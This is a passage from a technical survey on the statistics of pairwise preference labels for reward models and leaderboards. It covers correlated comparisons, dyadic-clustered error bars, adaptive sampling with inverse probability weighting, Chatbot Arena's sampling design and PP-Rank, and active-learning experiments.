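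A ranking by one annotator is the clearest case. Suppose the annotator ranks K equally good responses, so that every order is equally likely. A beats B half of the time and beats C half of the time. With independent labels, A would beat both of them a quarter of the time. In a ranking it does so a third of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to come first. The covariance between the two labels is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which gives z₁ = v/12, z₂ = v/2 and r = 1/6. The factor simplifies to

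1 + 2(K−2)/6 = (K+1)/3.

The six pairs from a ranking of four responses carry as much information as 3.6 independent labels, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as 10.8. With nine responses, the usual standard errors, which treat the pairs as independent, are too small by a factor of 1.8, and a nominal 95% interval covers the target about 72% of the time.

Correlated errors sometimes cancel out. If an annotator undervalues response B, A's lead over B looks too large and B's lead over C looks too small by the same amount. Adding the two leads to compare A with C removes both errors. A team that ignores the correlation would report an error bar that is too wide for that comparison and one that is too narrow for the average effect of a feature.

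One alternative is to model the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of nine responses, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. It gives each pair the same win probability as Bradley-Terry and accounts for the correlation between comparisons, but its error bars also depend on the model being correct.

The exception covers the gradient but not the loss. Suppose one response in ten is outstanding and beats ordinary responses 95% of the time, all other comparisons are even, and the reward model predicts these probabilities perfectly. The expected loss is then 0.20 for a pair with one outstanding and one ordinary response, and 0.69 for an even match. All of an outstanding response's pairs with ordinary responses share this low loss, so r is about 0.13 for the loss, even though it is zero for the gradient. The 36 pairs among nine responses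 therefore estimate the loss only about as precisely as 13 independent pairs would. A team that treats the pairs as independent could report correct error bars for the weights but an error bar for held-out loss that should be 1.7 times as wide. Held-out accuracy has the same problem.

A team can look for these correlations in held-out labels. For two comparisons that share a response, it lists the shared response first, subtracts the predicted probability from each label, y − σ(d), and multiplies the two differences. The average product should be close to zero if the exception holds. A clearly positive average when different raters made the two comparisons points to misspecification. If the average is positive only when the same person made both, that person's errors are the more likely cause. An average near zero is weaker evidence, because positive and negative products can cancel.

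### InstructGPT's rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that comparisons that shared a response caused a problem in training InstructGPT's reward model. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which was quicker than judging pairs separately, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's data set had about 33,000 training prompts, so it contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

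The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one data set, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They had already found that it tended to overfit when it went through the data more than once. Shuffling had a similar effect within one pass, because each of the K responses to a prompt took part in K−1 separate updates. With nine responses, the model trained on each one eight times.

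They then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so that each prompt contributed to one update. The model processed each response only once, so a prompt with nine responses needed 9 passes through the network instead of 36. Overfitting stopped, and validation accuracy and loss improved considerably.

The labels were the same, so extra information can't explain the improvement. Grouping changed how often the network updated on each response. Dividing by the number of pairs also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, as Lambert's textbook notes, so either change could have contributed.

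Grouping doesn't correct the error bars. The network would still have learned from one annotator's ranking of each set of responses, and the (K+1)/3 calculation would still apply to responses of similar quality. The noise wasn't negligible either, since InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. It is safer to calculate error bars using a sample size of 33,000 rankings than one of up to 1.2 million pairs.

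The overfitting depends on the type of model. If a team freezes the network and trains the final layer to the minimum of a convex loss, the order of the updates doesn't affect the result. A large network trained for one pass stops well before any such minimum, so the number of updates per response matters.

### Choosing responses in the degenerate case

The exception makes the average gradient degenerate, which violates the non-degeneracy condition in the item-level theory of Wang and colleagues. If the judge also predicts the true preference probabilities, the projections from true and predicted labels are both zero. The theory's best sampling rule depends on the difference between these projections, so every response scores zero and the rule can't distinguish between them.

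Precision then depends on a smaller term that the theory normally ignores. Suppose a team selects response i with probability π_i and raters compare every pair among the selected responses. Let v_ij be the label variance for a pair multiplied by the squared length of H⁻¹x_ij. The total variance of the weights is then proportional to

Σ_{i<j} v_ij / (π_i π_j).

In the ordinary case, the variance that selection adds has one leading term per item, so the team can score each item separately. In the degenerate case, the value of selecting a response depends on how likely the team is to select others worth comparing with it. Wang and colleagues say their framework still works in this case with rules that aren't optimal, but they leave the optimal rule as an open problem.

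If the team knew every v_ij, a computer could find the best probabilities, because the sum is convex in their logarithms. But the team would have to estimate N(N−1)/2 values of v_ij from a small pilot sample, and the theory would also have to account for errors in the estimated probabilities. If the labels belong to items, as in Wang and colleagues' setting, the error bars need new theory too, because degenerate averages over all pairs of items generally have a limit that is not normal. Preference labels with their own independent noise avoid that difficulty, since for fixed responses the average gradient is a sum of independent terms.

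A team that draws pairs directly avoids the open problem. The variance of its estimate is proportional to Σ v_ij/π_ij, which has one term per pair, so the rule that combines label error with leverage still applies.

Real reward models are probably slightly misspecified, which makes them nearly but not exactly degenerate. If r = 0.02 and raters compare every pair among K selected responses, the z₁ part of the variance first exceeds the z₂ part at K = 27. With far fewer responses, a rule based on the first-order projection would target the smaller source of error.

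### Why the classical proof fails

The standard way to prove bounds for U-statistics is the regrouping described earlier, which arranges the pairs in blocks so that no two pairs in a block share an item. For four responses, the blocks are AB with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. When K is even, this method treats K responses as equivalent to K/2 independent pairs, which is the worst case in the variance formula.

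This argument fails under unequal selection. Suppose A is unusual and the selection rule labels only AB, AC and AD. Each grouping then contains only one labelled pair, so there are no independent pairs to average within a group. Pairs without a common response may also stop being independent, because under a fixed budget, more labels go to A's pairs when A is unusual, which lowers the chance that raters see CD or EF.

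Clémençon and colleagues find a related problem even when pairs are drawn uniformly at random. The sampled losses are independent only once the data are fixed, so a standard measure of a model class's flexibility, which relies on independent blocks, doesn't apply to sampled pairs.

Davy and colleagues get round this by conditioning on the pool. They split the error in the estimated loss into two parts:

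(weighted loss − full-pool loss) + (full-pool loss − target risk).

The first part treats the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in the lottery. If the lottery draws each pair independently, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, limits the error. The inequality also works if the lottery draws a fixed number of pairs and the draws are negatively associated, meaning roughly that selecting some pairs makes selecting others less likely. The second part is an equal-weight average over all pairs, so the block argument is valid again. For preference labels, the full-pool loss has to include the answers raters would have given to every pair. The split also requires sampling probabilities that don't depend on those answers, and this condition fails if the sampling rule uses labels from earlier rounds.

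### Bounds from a dependency graph

Another approach is to draw a graph with one node for each labelled pair and a line between any two pairs that share a response, then colour the nodes so that no line joins two of the same colour. Pairs of the same colour have no response in common, so they are independent. Colouring all the pairs among an even number of responses is the same task as scheduling a round-robin tournament in which every player has one match per round. Each response is a player and each colour is a round, so four responses need three colours.

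Svante Janson's 2004 paper, *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables*, turns the number of colours into a probability bound. If n losses all lie between 0 and M, and the graph needs c colours, the chance that the average loss exceeds its expected value by more than t is at most

exp(−2nt² / (cM²)).

This is the usual bound for n/c independent losses. The proof splits the sum into sums of independent variables, one for each colour, as explained in the survey *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (2022). Janson also allows a fractional colouring, which can make c smaller. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) applies the method to ranking. Finding the smallest fractional colouring is NP-hard in general but easy for some regular layouts.

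Vizing's theorem guarantees that m + 1 colours are enough if no response appears in more than m labelled pairs. Suppose a team fixes 5,000 comparisons before seeing any responses, and no response appears more than four times. Five colours are then enough, so the bound treats the labels as at least 1,000 independent ones. If r is 0.02 and every response appears four times, the variance formula gives about 4,500. The bound is lower because it holds for every possible pattern of dependence on that graph. *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces* (2012) notes that Janson's other bounds, which use the variance of each term, are tighter when the variances are small.

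Dependency graphs also help justify error bars based on the normal distribution. As Féray (2016) summarises, the sum of the dependent variables is approximately normal if the number of lines at each node doesn't grow too fast. A data set in which one response appears in half of the comparisons would be a poor candidate for this approximation.

These graphs show which pairs share a response, but not how the selection of one pair depends on another. If a rule compares every pair in the pool before choosing, each pair's selection may depend on all the others. The graph then needs a line between every two nodes and guarantees no more than one independent pair. A team can avoid this by treating the responses as fixed and using the graph only for noise in the labels. Pairs need no line between them if their comparison noise is independent, but a rater's error about one response links all of that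 rater's comparisons that include it.

Zhou and colleagues take a different approach to sampling during training. They measure how much the learned model changes when one training item changes, and add a penalty for how far the sampling scheme is from uniform. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over training steps. If every step draws from the same tenth of the pairs, the penalty grows by log 10, or about 2.3, per step. After 5,000 steps on 5,000 items, it is about 11,500, and their bound, ignoring constants, is more than 100 times the largest possible loss. The guarantee is therefore useful only for schemes close to uniform.

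### Error bars that allow for overlap

In practice, a team can estimate the correlations from its own data. Let g_k be the fitted gradient for labelled pair k. For unweighted training on n pairs, the estimated covariance of the weights is

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹ / n²,

where V adds up the products g_k g_lᵀ over every two pairs k and l that might be correlated. If all pairs are independent, V contains only the product of each gradient with itself.

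If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the simplest solution is to cluster by prompt. The team adds up the gradients within each prompt, multiplies each total by its own transpose, and sums the results. This allows any pattern of correlation within a prompt, including correlations from shared responses, an annotator's ranking or the prompt's difficulty. It requires many independent prompts. With only one, the fitted gradients add up to zero, so the estimated uncertainty would also be zero.

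Clustering by prompt isn't enough if raters compare responses across prompts, because a chain of comparisons can link the whole data set. Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) explains that researchers commonly allow correlation only between observations of the same two countries in different years. That leaves out, for example, correlation between France's trade with Germany and its trade with Italy. Dyadic clustering allows for such correlation by assuming independence only between pairs that share no member. Aronow, Samii and Assenova developed a variance estimator for such data in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013).

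A shortcut avoids checking every two pairs for overlap. Let G_i be the sum of the gradients over all labelled pairs that contain response i. If no pair appears twice, then

V = Σ_i G_i G_iᵀ − Σ_k g_k g_kᵀ.

Suppose a model has one weight and four labelled pairs, with gradients of 0.3 for AB, 0.4 for AC, −0.5 for DE and −0.2 for DF. The squared gradients add up to 0.54, which is V if the pairs are independent. The totals for A to F are 0.7, 0.3, 0.4, −0.7, −0.5 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 1.52. Dyadic clustering therefore gives V = 1.52 − 0.54 = 0.98, which makes the standard error 35% larger. Four pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate, and in small samples the formula can give a negative variance.

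The right grouping depends on how the team collected the comparisons.

| How the team collects comparisons | Pairs that may be correlated |
|---|---|
| One fresh pair per prompt | None |
| Several responses per prompt, compared within the prompt | Pairs from the same prompt |
| Comparisons across prompts | Pairs that have at least one prompt in common |
| Any of these, with few raters | Also pairs labelled by the same rater |

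For comparisons across prompts, the shared member should be the prompt, because different responses to the same prompt can also be related. The shortcut then needs a small change, since two pairs can share both prompts.

The same approach works with sampling weights. With inverse probability weighting, the weighted gradients go into V. With augmented weighting, every pair in the pool, whether or not a rater saw it, contributes a gradient based on its corrected label, and the pool size replaces n.

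Clémençon and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for averages over sampled pairs, because calculating the variance exactly would involve nearly all the pairs in the pool. For comparisons within prompts, the team draws whole prompts at random with replacement, refits the weights, and repeats this many times. Resampling individual pairs would break up the groups and again treat comparisons that share a response as independent.

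## Selection that depends on earlier labels

When active learning runs in rounds, each round's sampling probabilities depend on earlier labels, so the labelled data are not independent and the central limit theorem for independent data doesn't apply. Inverse probability weighting still works if each label's weight is based on the pair's sampling probability when it was drawn.

### A two-round example

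The toy reward model from earlier has one weight, θ, on whether a response contains a worked example. Half of the pool is coding pairs, in which raters prefer the worked example 90% of the time. The other half is casual chat, in which they prefer it 50% of the time. θ is the same for both kinds of pair, so the model's best prediction for the whole pool is 70%, or θ ≈ 0.85.

The team buys one label per round. In round one, the computer picks a coding pair with probability 0.5. In round two, that probability is 0.2 if the first rater preferred the worked example and 0.8 otherwise. Each label's weight is the pool's share of that kind of pair, 0.5, divided by the probability of picking that kind in that round.

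| First rater's choice | Chance of a coding pair in round two | Weight if coding | Weight if chat | Chance that the second rater prefers the worked example | Variance of the weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 58% | 0.253 |
| Other response | 0.8 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 82% | 0.403 |

The labels are clearly dependent, since the second one has a 58% or 82% chance of favouring the worked example, depending on the first. But if the first rater chose the worked example, the average weighted gradient in round two is

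0.2 × 2.5 × [σ(θ) − 0.9] + 0.8 × 0.625 × [σ(θ) − 0.5] = σ(θ) − 0.7.

If the first rater chose the other response, the probabilities and weights swap, and the average is again σ(θ) − 0.7. It equals zero at θ ≈ 0.85 in both cases.

Guo and Xu (2026) prove the general result in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. Given everything that happened before the current round, the lottery's outcome is independent of the answer the rater would give, so the earlier proof for fixed probabilities applies within each round. The average weight is 1, so the weighted gradient equals, on average, the gradient for the target population.

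### Replacing independence with a martingale

At the target θ*, each weighted gradient has mean zero given everything that came before it, so the running total of these gradients is a martingale. A standard example of a martingale is the total winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results. The gambler's expected gain is zero however the stakes are chosen.

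Such a total is approximately normal, by a martingale central limit theorem, if two further conditions hold. No single term may dominate the total, and the average variance of the terms, each calculated given the data before it, must converge to a fixed value. An exploration floor, a minimum selection probability for every pair, meets the first condition by capping the weights. The second condition depends on the selection rule. If the rule in the example kept reacting to the first label in every later round, 70% of runs would have a variance of 0.253 and 30% would have 0.403, so estimates from many runs would follow a mixture of two normal distributions.

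Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, stabilise the variance with a different weight, the square root of the ratio of a fixed reference probability to the actual one. The variance contains the squared weight, so the actual probability cancels and the variance no longer depends on the history. But square-root weights don't restore the average gradient. In the two-round example, they would centre the second round on 63% or 77%, depending on the first label. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the outcome model is correct. The gradient then averages zero for every kind of pair, and any weight known before the label keeps that average at zero.

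If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, unweighted training still converges to the true scores when selection depends on earlier labels, but the usual error bars can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule that chooses between two options according to how likely each is to be the better one. The options were equally good, so neither had an advantage that would make the rule settle on it. After 1,000 steps, the ordinary average for one option, divided by its standard error, had a visibly non-normal distribution, and square-root weights brought it much closer to normal. Unweighted training therefore gives correct error bars only if the model is correct and the mix of selected pairs stabilizes.

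### Rules that settle in different places

A misspecified model can prevent a selection rule from settling even if the weights are bounded. Guo and Xu simulated LinUCB, a common algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. Each option had the same average reward in every situation, but the algorithm's model required predictions to be proportional to a variable that was either −4 or 1. The fitted slope therefore depended on how often the algorithm had tried the option in each situation, and the slope determined how often it tried the option next. Chance results early on pushed each run towards one of two self-reinforcing outcomes. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps, with every selection probability at least 0.01, the weighted estimate stayed centred on the target, but its distribution was far from normal.

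Such an estimate may still have valid error bars. If the probabilities settle within each run, the error divided by that run's own standard error is approximately normal, by a more general martingale theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee this if the probabilities keep drifting, as they can when two options are tied.

A selection rule that changes smoothly is safer. Guo and Xu show that selection probabilities settle more reliably if they vary gradually with the estimated scores and never fall below a fixed floor. A softmax rule, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score divided by a "temperature", meets both conditions if the temperature is high enough. Taking the k highest-scoring pairs is an abrupt rule, because a tiny change in one score can move a pair in or out of the selected set.

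### Chatbot Arena's 2024 design

Public leaderboards rank AI models and don't train reward models, but they are the best-documented use of this mathematics. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the site's original design. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. For each new vote, the design picks a pair of models a with probability proportional to

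√(s_a/n_a) − √(s_a/(n_a + 1)),

where n_a is the number of votes on that pair so far and s_a is an estimated variance. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of the pair's win rate. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 25 votes and the other has 100, the pair with 25 is about eight times as likely to get the next vote.

The scores minimise the sum of the logistic losses, each divided by the probability of selecting its pair. All pairs of models therefore count equally in the target, however often visitors see them. Chiang and colleagues calculate "sandwich" standard errors, of the form H⁻¹VH⁻¹ described earlier, which don't require the Bradley-Terry model to be right. The martingale conditions they state require every pair's probability to stay above some fixed positive number and to converge.

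A simulation tested the rule on votes generated from scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2, random selection needed 6,800 votes and the active rule needed 4,400. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, random selection needed 17,200 and the active rule needed 16,400, only about 5% fewer. The smaller reduction makes sense because the rule targets individual win rates, whereas each score combines votes from many pairs. The simulated voters followed Bradley-Terry exactly, so the simulation didn't test votes that depart from that model, which is the case where the weights matter most.

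### Unequal sampling on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Arena did not appear to follow this rule. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, ten times the highest rate for any model from the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI and Google each received about 20% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Singh and colleagues recommended a return to the 2024 rule. Several of them work for Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

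LMArena confirmed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. It disputed other claims, including one about the share of open models, which it put at 40.9% when counting models such as Llama and Gemma.

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, calls the chance of showing a public model "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. Arena still doesn't describe its sampling as the 2024 rule. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave new and leading models as examples of what Arena shows more often. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The same update replaced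 bootstrap intervals with intervals based on the central limit theorem. The new weights widened the intervals and produced more ties.

The policy also overstates what reweighting can do by claiming that it keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the probabilities. No weight can supply votes for two models that never meet, which can happen if one retires before the other arrives. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly left the site, though Arena's official list of retired models had only 47. Weights based on how often models appear also can't correct for a change in the prompts. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. Prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding, so a model that collected most of its votes earlier faced easier questions.

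Unequal sampling also reduces precision, because the weighted scores depend heavily on the few votes for rarely shown pairs. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, where the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### PP-Rank

Sargent and colleagues designed their method, PP-Rank, to narrow such intervals with the help of an AI judge. Let g(X, a, Y; θ) be the gradient of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood when models a answer prompt X and the vote is Y. Let f_a(X) be the judge's predicted vote. With T human votes and N prompts that only the judge has assessed, PP-Rank solves

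(1/N) Σ_i Σ_a λ_a g(X̃_i, a, f_a(X̃_i); θ) + (1/T) Σ_t (1/π_t(A_t)) × [g(X_t, A_t, Y_t; θ) − λ_{A_t} g(X_t, A_t, f_{A_t}(X_t); θ)] = 0.

Here A_t is the pair of models in vote t, and π_t(A_t) is the probability of showing that pair at that vote. This is augmented weighting, except that the probability can change from vote to vote.

Each λ_a plays the same role as λ in PPI++. Sargent and colleagues derive the values of λ_a that minimise the total variance of the scores. These values depend on the judge's accuracy and on how often each pair appears. Estimating them from the same votes adds an error too small to affect the confidence intervals in large samples. For simplicity, they used one λ for all pairs in the main experiments.

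Their theorem assumes that prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the probabilities converge, and that every pair's probability stays above a fixed floor. The selection rule may use the judge-only prompts as well as past votes. That makes the two sums in the equation dependent, so the proof combines them in a single martingale.

Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank with ten language models and about 64,000 prompts. A reward model stood in for the voters, and the average of ten AI judges supplied the predictions. Each of 1,000 trials used 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 judge-only prompts. All four selection rules chose uniformly 10% of the time. For the rest:

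- "Greedy" compared models from the current top five.
- "Uncertainty" favoured models with close scores.
- "Arena 2024" followed the rule of Chiang and colleagues.
- "Arena 2025" gave the top 30% of models three times the weight of the others.

The table shows the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals among the 45 differences between models' scores.

| Selection rule | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank | Reduction in mean squared error with PP-Rank |
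|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% | 36% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% | 33% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% | 30% |
| Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% | 34% |

The last column compares PP-Rank with weighted human votes alone. PPI++ also uses the judge, but it failed because it doesn't weight for unequal sampling. Its intervals were centred on the wrong scores, and because they were narrower, they missed the true scores more often. The Arena 2024 rule spreads votes almost evenly in this setting, so the weights hardly matter. The 87% and 88% figures are not a concern, because the lowest of 45 simulated coverage rates would be about that low even if every true rate were 90%.

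Lowering mean squared error by 36% is roughly equivalent to collecting 56% more human votes. In a separate test with 200 trials, Sargent and colleagues counted how often the intervals identified the best model with confidence. The intervals did so in 38% of trials with uniform sampling and weighted human votes, 52% with a rule that targeted the question, and 74% with the same rule and PP-Rank.

### Why random sampling has to continue

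To save money, a platform may want to favour comparisons between cheap models and show costlier pairs only as often as precision requires. A better judge lets it lower the exploration floor, which is the minimum probability of showing each pair. PP-Rank estimates how far the floor can fall before the method's worst-case variance exceeds that of weighted human votes at the original floor.

In a simulation with four models, priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, this reduced the cost of running the models by 52.6% when the judge gave the true preference probabilities. The saving was 14.3% with a judge halfway between that one and a useless one, and 0.2% with the useless one. Precision stayed about the same or improved slightly, and each comparison still took one human vote.

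But the floor can't fall to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of showing some pair tends to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate has an error that shrinks like 1/√T. The exception is when the judge predicts every individual vote exactly, and knowing the true preference probabilities isn't enough to do that.

The result allows slower learning. Suppose the probability of showing a pair at vote t falls like 1/√t. After 10,000 votes, the platform has shown that pair only about 200 times. The error in the pair's estimate after T votes shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many votes instead of four times as many. Guo and Xu prove that estimates can remain approximately normal at such slower rates, as long as the probabilities fall more slowly than 1/t and settle into a regular pattern.

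### From leaderboards to reward models

The unbiased estimating equation also applies to reward models, with any loss and any number of parameters, but the confidence intervals are harder to extend to them.

Ten models form only 45 pairs, so the minimum probability of selecting each pair can stay at 0.1/45, or about 0.002, as votes accumulate. A reward model's pool can contain 12.5 million pairs. If half of a 5,000-label budget goes to uniform sampling, the minimum is 0.0002, and it approaches zero as the pool grows. The reward model can still learn because pairs share features, but the theorem would need a different condition, such as a minimum set at a fixed fraction of the average selection probability.

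The leaderboard argument also fails when responses recur across rounds, because it relies on a new prompt for every vote. In a reward model's pool, response A may appear in round one and again in round five. By then A is part of the history, and if A is unusual, the gradients for its new pairs no longer average to zero over the population of responses.

When selection depends on earlier labels, one way to handle it is to extend the method of Davy and colleagues, which separates the lottery error, caused by randomly selecting pairs, from the variation between pools. With the pool and the raters' answers held fixed, each round's lottery error still averages zero given the earlier rounds. Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's, can then bound the lottery error.

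This approach should work for a frozen network with a small, fixed number of trainable weights, but the theorems of Sargent and colleagues and of Guo and Xu don't cover it. They also don't show that dyadic clustering gives correct error bars when earlier labels influence which pairs the team selects. Training a final layer of 4,096 weights on 5,000 labels is also far from the large-sample setting that all these results assume. If the team retrains the whole network each round, the loss may not even have a unique minimiser.

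### Lost probabilities, changing pools and early stopping

Teams often fail to record the selection probabilities, and they can't recover them by recomputing with the current reward model, because that model has already learned from the labels. In the two-round example, if the team lost the round-one probability of 0.5 and used the round-two probabilities for both labels, the weight on the first label would depend on that label, and the first-round estimate would average 66% instead of 70%. A team should save each probability when the lottery runs, or at least the exact model, pool and rule needed to reproduce it.

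The pool can also change because the team removes pairs after labelling them. In the earlier pool of 10,000 pairs, raters agreed with the reward model 86.4% of the time. After the team labels 1,000 close calls and removes them, the agreement rate among the other 9,000 is 90.2%. If the team based its weights only on the remaining pairs, then from round two onwards it would estimate the agreement rate for those pairs instead of the original pool. To estimate the original pool's rate, the team adds the 1,000 known labels, each with a weight of 1, to the weighted labels from the remaining pairs.

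New responses from an updated chatbot raise a different problem because they change the target. To get the best scores for the latest pool, the team has to reweight the old labels, as Ackermann and colleagues do, or leave them out.

Stopping when the results look good biases even simple averages. Suppose two chatbot versions are equally good, and a team stops after one vote if the new version wins but collects a second vote if it loses. The new version's average share of wins is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval also raises the error rate. With ten equally spaced checks, a test with a nominal 5% error rate finds a difference that doesn't exist about 19% of the time. PP-Rank's guarantee applies only at an evaluation time chosen in advance. Arena's stopping time depends on the votes, because it collects at least 1,000 and then continues until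 a model's rating stabilises.

A team that wants to stop early can use an e-process, which measures evidence as the winnings from a series of fair bets. For example, the team could start with $1 and bet 20% of the current total on the new version before each vote, so a win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the versions are equally good, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. If the new version wins 60% of votes, the total typically takes about 150 votes to reach $20. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) combines an e-process with active selection of prompts and builds a full ranking from the pairwise tests. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies e-processes to benchmark leaderboards.

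Picking the best of several attempts causes a related bias. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and argued that choosing the highest scorer inflates its rating. LMArena replied that the boost is only about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. Arena now marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after the model's release. A team that picks its selection rule or stopping point by looking at the results can similarly guard against this bias by estimating the final accuracy from a fresh random sample of labels.

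## Experiments with neural networks

In most published experiments on language-model preference data, the best active rule beats random selection, though some popular rules do worse than random. Of the five studies below, only one used human labels for its training pairs, and none weighted the loss to correct for selection.

### Reward models trained on selected pairs

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, including random selection, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote the responses, and an existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human raters. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts and used each method to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates. They then retrained a small network that turns a fixed embedding (a list of numbers summarising the prompt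 and response) into a score.

The trained reward models were tested on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. Models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules, which select for both uncertain labels and varied features, ranked the responses best and picked the best single responses. Their results also varied least over five repeated runs. Small batches with frequent retraining helped these two rules but had no clear effect on the others.

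Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made learning more efficient in most cases, and entropy sampling improved the most. A likely reason is that responses with similar scores are less often near-copies when they come from different prompts, and the reward model learns little from labels on near-copies. The benefit may be smaller with human raters than with the stand-in rater, though, since people may find comparisons across prompts harder.

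Zhao and Jun used real human labels from Anthropic's collection. They froze a Gemma 2 language model with 2 billion parameters and trained only a linear layer on top, adding 50 labelled pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, their near-tie rule predicted the human choices on held-out pairs better than random selection and four other active rules. With D-optimal design, predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while picking the closest calls worked poorly at first and nearly caught up later.

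In a second test, each trained model picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models graded the picks. The near-tie rule did better than all five alternatives with both graders, but some confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

The first test is also relevant to correcting for selection bias. The held-out pairs were a random sample of the pool, the training used no weights, and a linear layer on a frozen network is probably misspecified, so selection should have caused some bias. At least for accuracy, that bias was smaller than the benefit of better-chosen labels. Weighting might have improved the result further, but the near-tie rule always takes the top-scoring pairs, so it provides no probabilities to weight by.

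### Gains on RewardBench 2

Melikidze and colleagues used a pipeline that picks two of thirty responses to each prompt. They trained a reward model on each set of selected pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a chatbot on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and tested it on four other benchmarks. The table shows the gains over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model.

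| Rule | Pair it picks | Responses the judge scores per prompt | Reward model's gain | Chatbot's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap, on optimistic estimates | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| DRTS | Largest gap, with random variation | 2 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
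| DTS | Two responses that may be the best | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DeltaQwen | One large and one small Qwen model | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, DeltaUCB, DRTS and MaxMin beat random selection, but InfoMax doesn't. However, MaxMin saves no labels because the judge has to score fifteen times as many responses.

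Active selection reduced the number of labelled pairs needed much more for chatbots than for reward models. With DeltaUCB or DRTS, a chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The paper's headline figure of one-sixth of the data comes from this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, roughly a third fewer, to match those trained on a full data set chosen without active selection. On two of the four prompt collections, the original preference data produced better reward models than any active rule. Both collections contained Skywork data, which its makers had curated for reward modelling.

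### Chatbots trained directly on selected pairs

The evidence is more mixed for chatbots trained with DPO. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that favours pairs whose gradients, calculated from the chatbot being trained, differ most from those of pairs already labelled. In each round, the chatbot wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, making 3,000 pairs, and the rule chose 50 for labelling. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and graded the finished chatbots.

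Lin and colleagues tested their selection rule on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, using one summarisation task and one task of answering long questions. Their rule generally earned the highest rewards, although in one setting the other methods had caught up by the last round. An older rule by Muldrew and colleagues, which relies partly on large predicted score gaps, did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that this older rule works early on, when many of the confident predictions are wrong and labels can correct them, but that later most predictions are right and labels only confirm them.

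*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule, which selects the prompts on which the chatbot is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The experiments covered four chatbots with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several AI judges and three runs per setting. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained chatbot's response to the starting model's.

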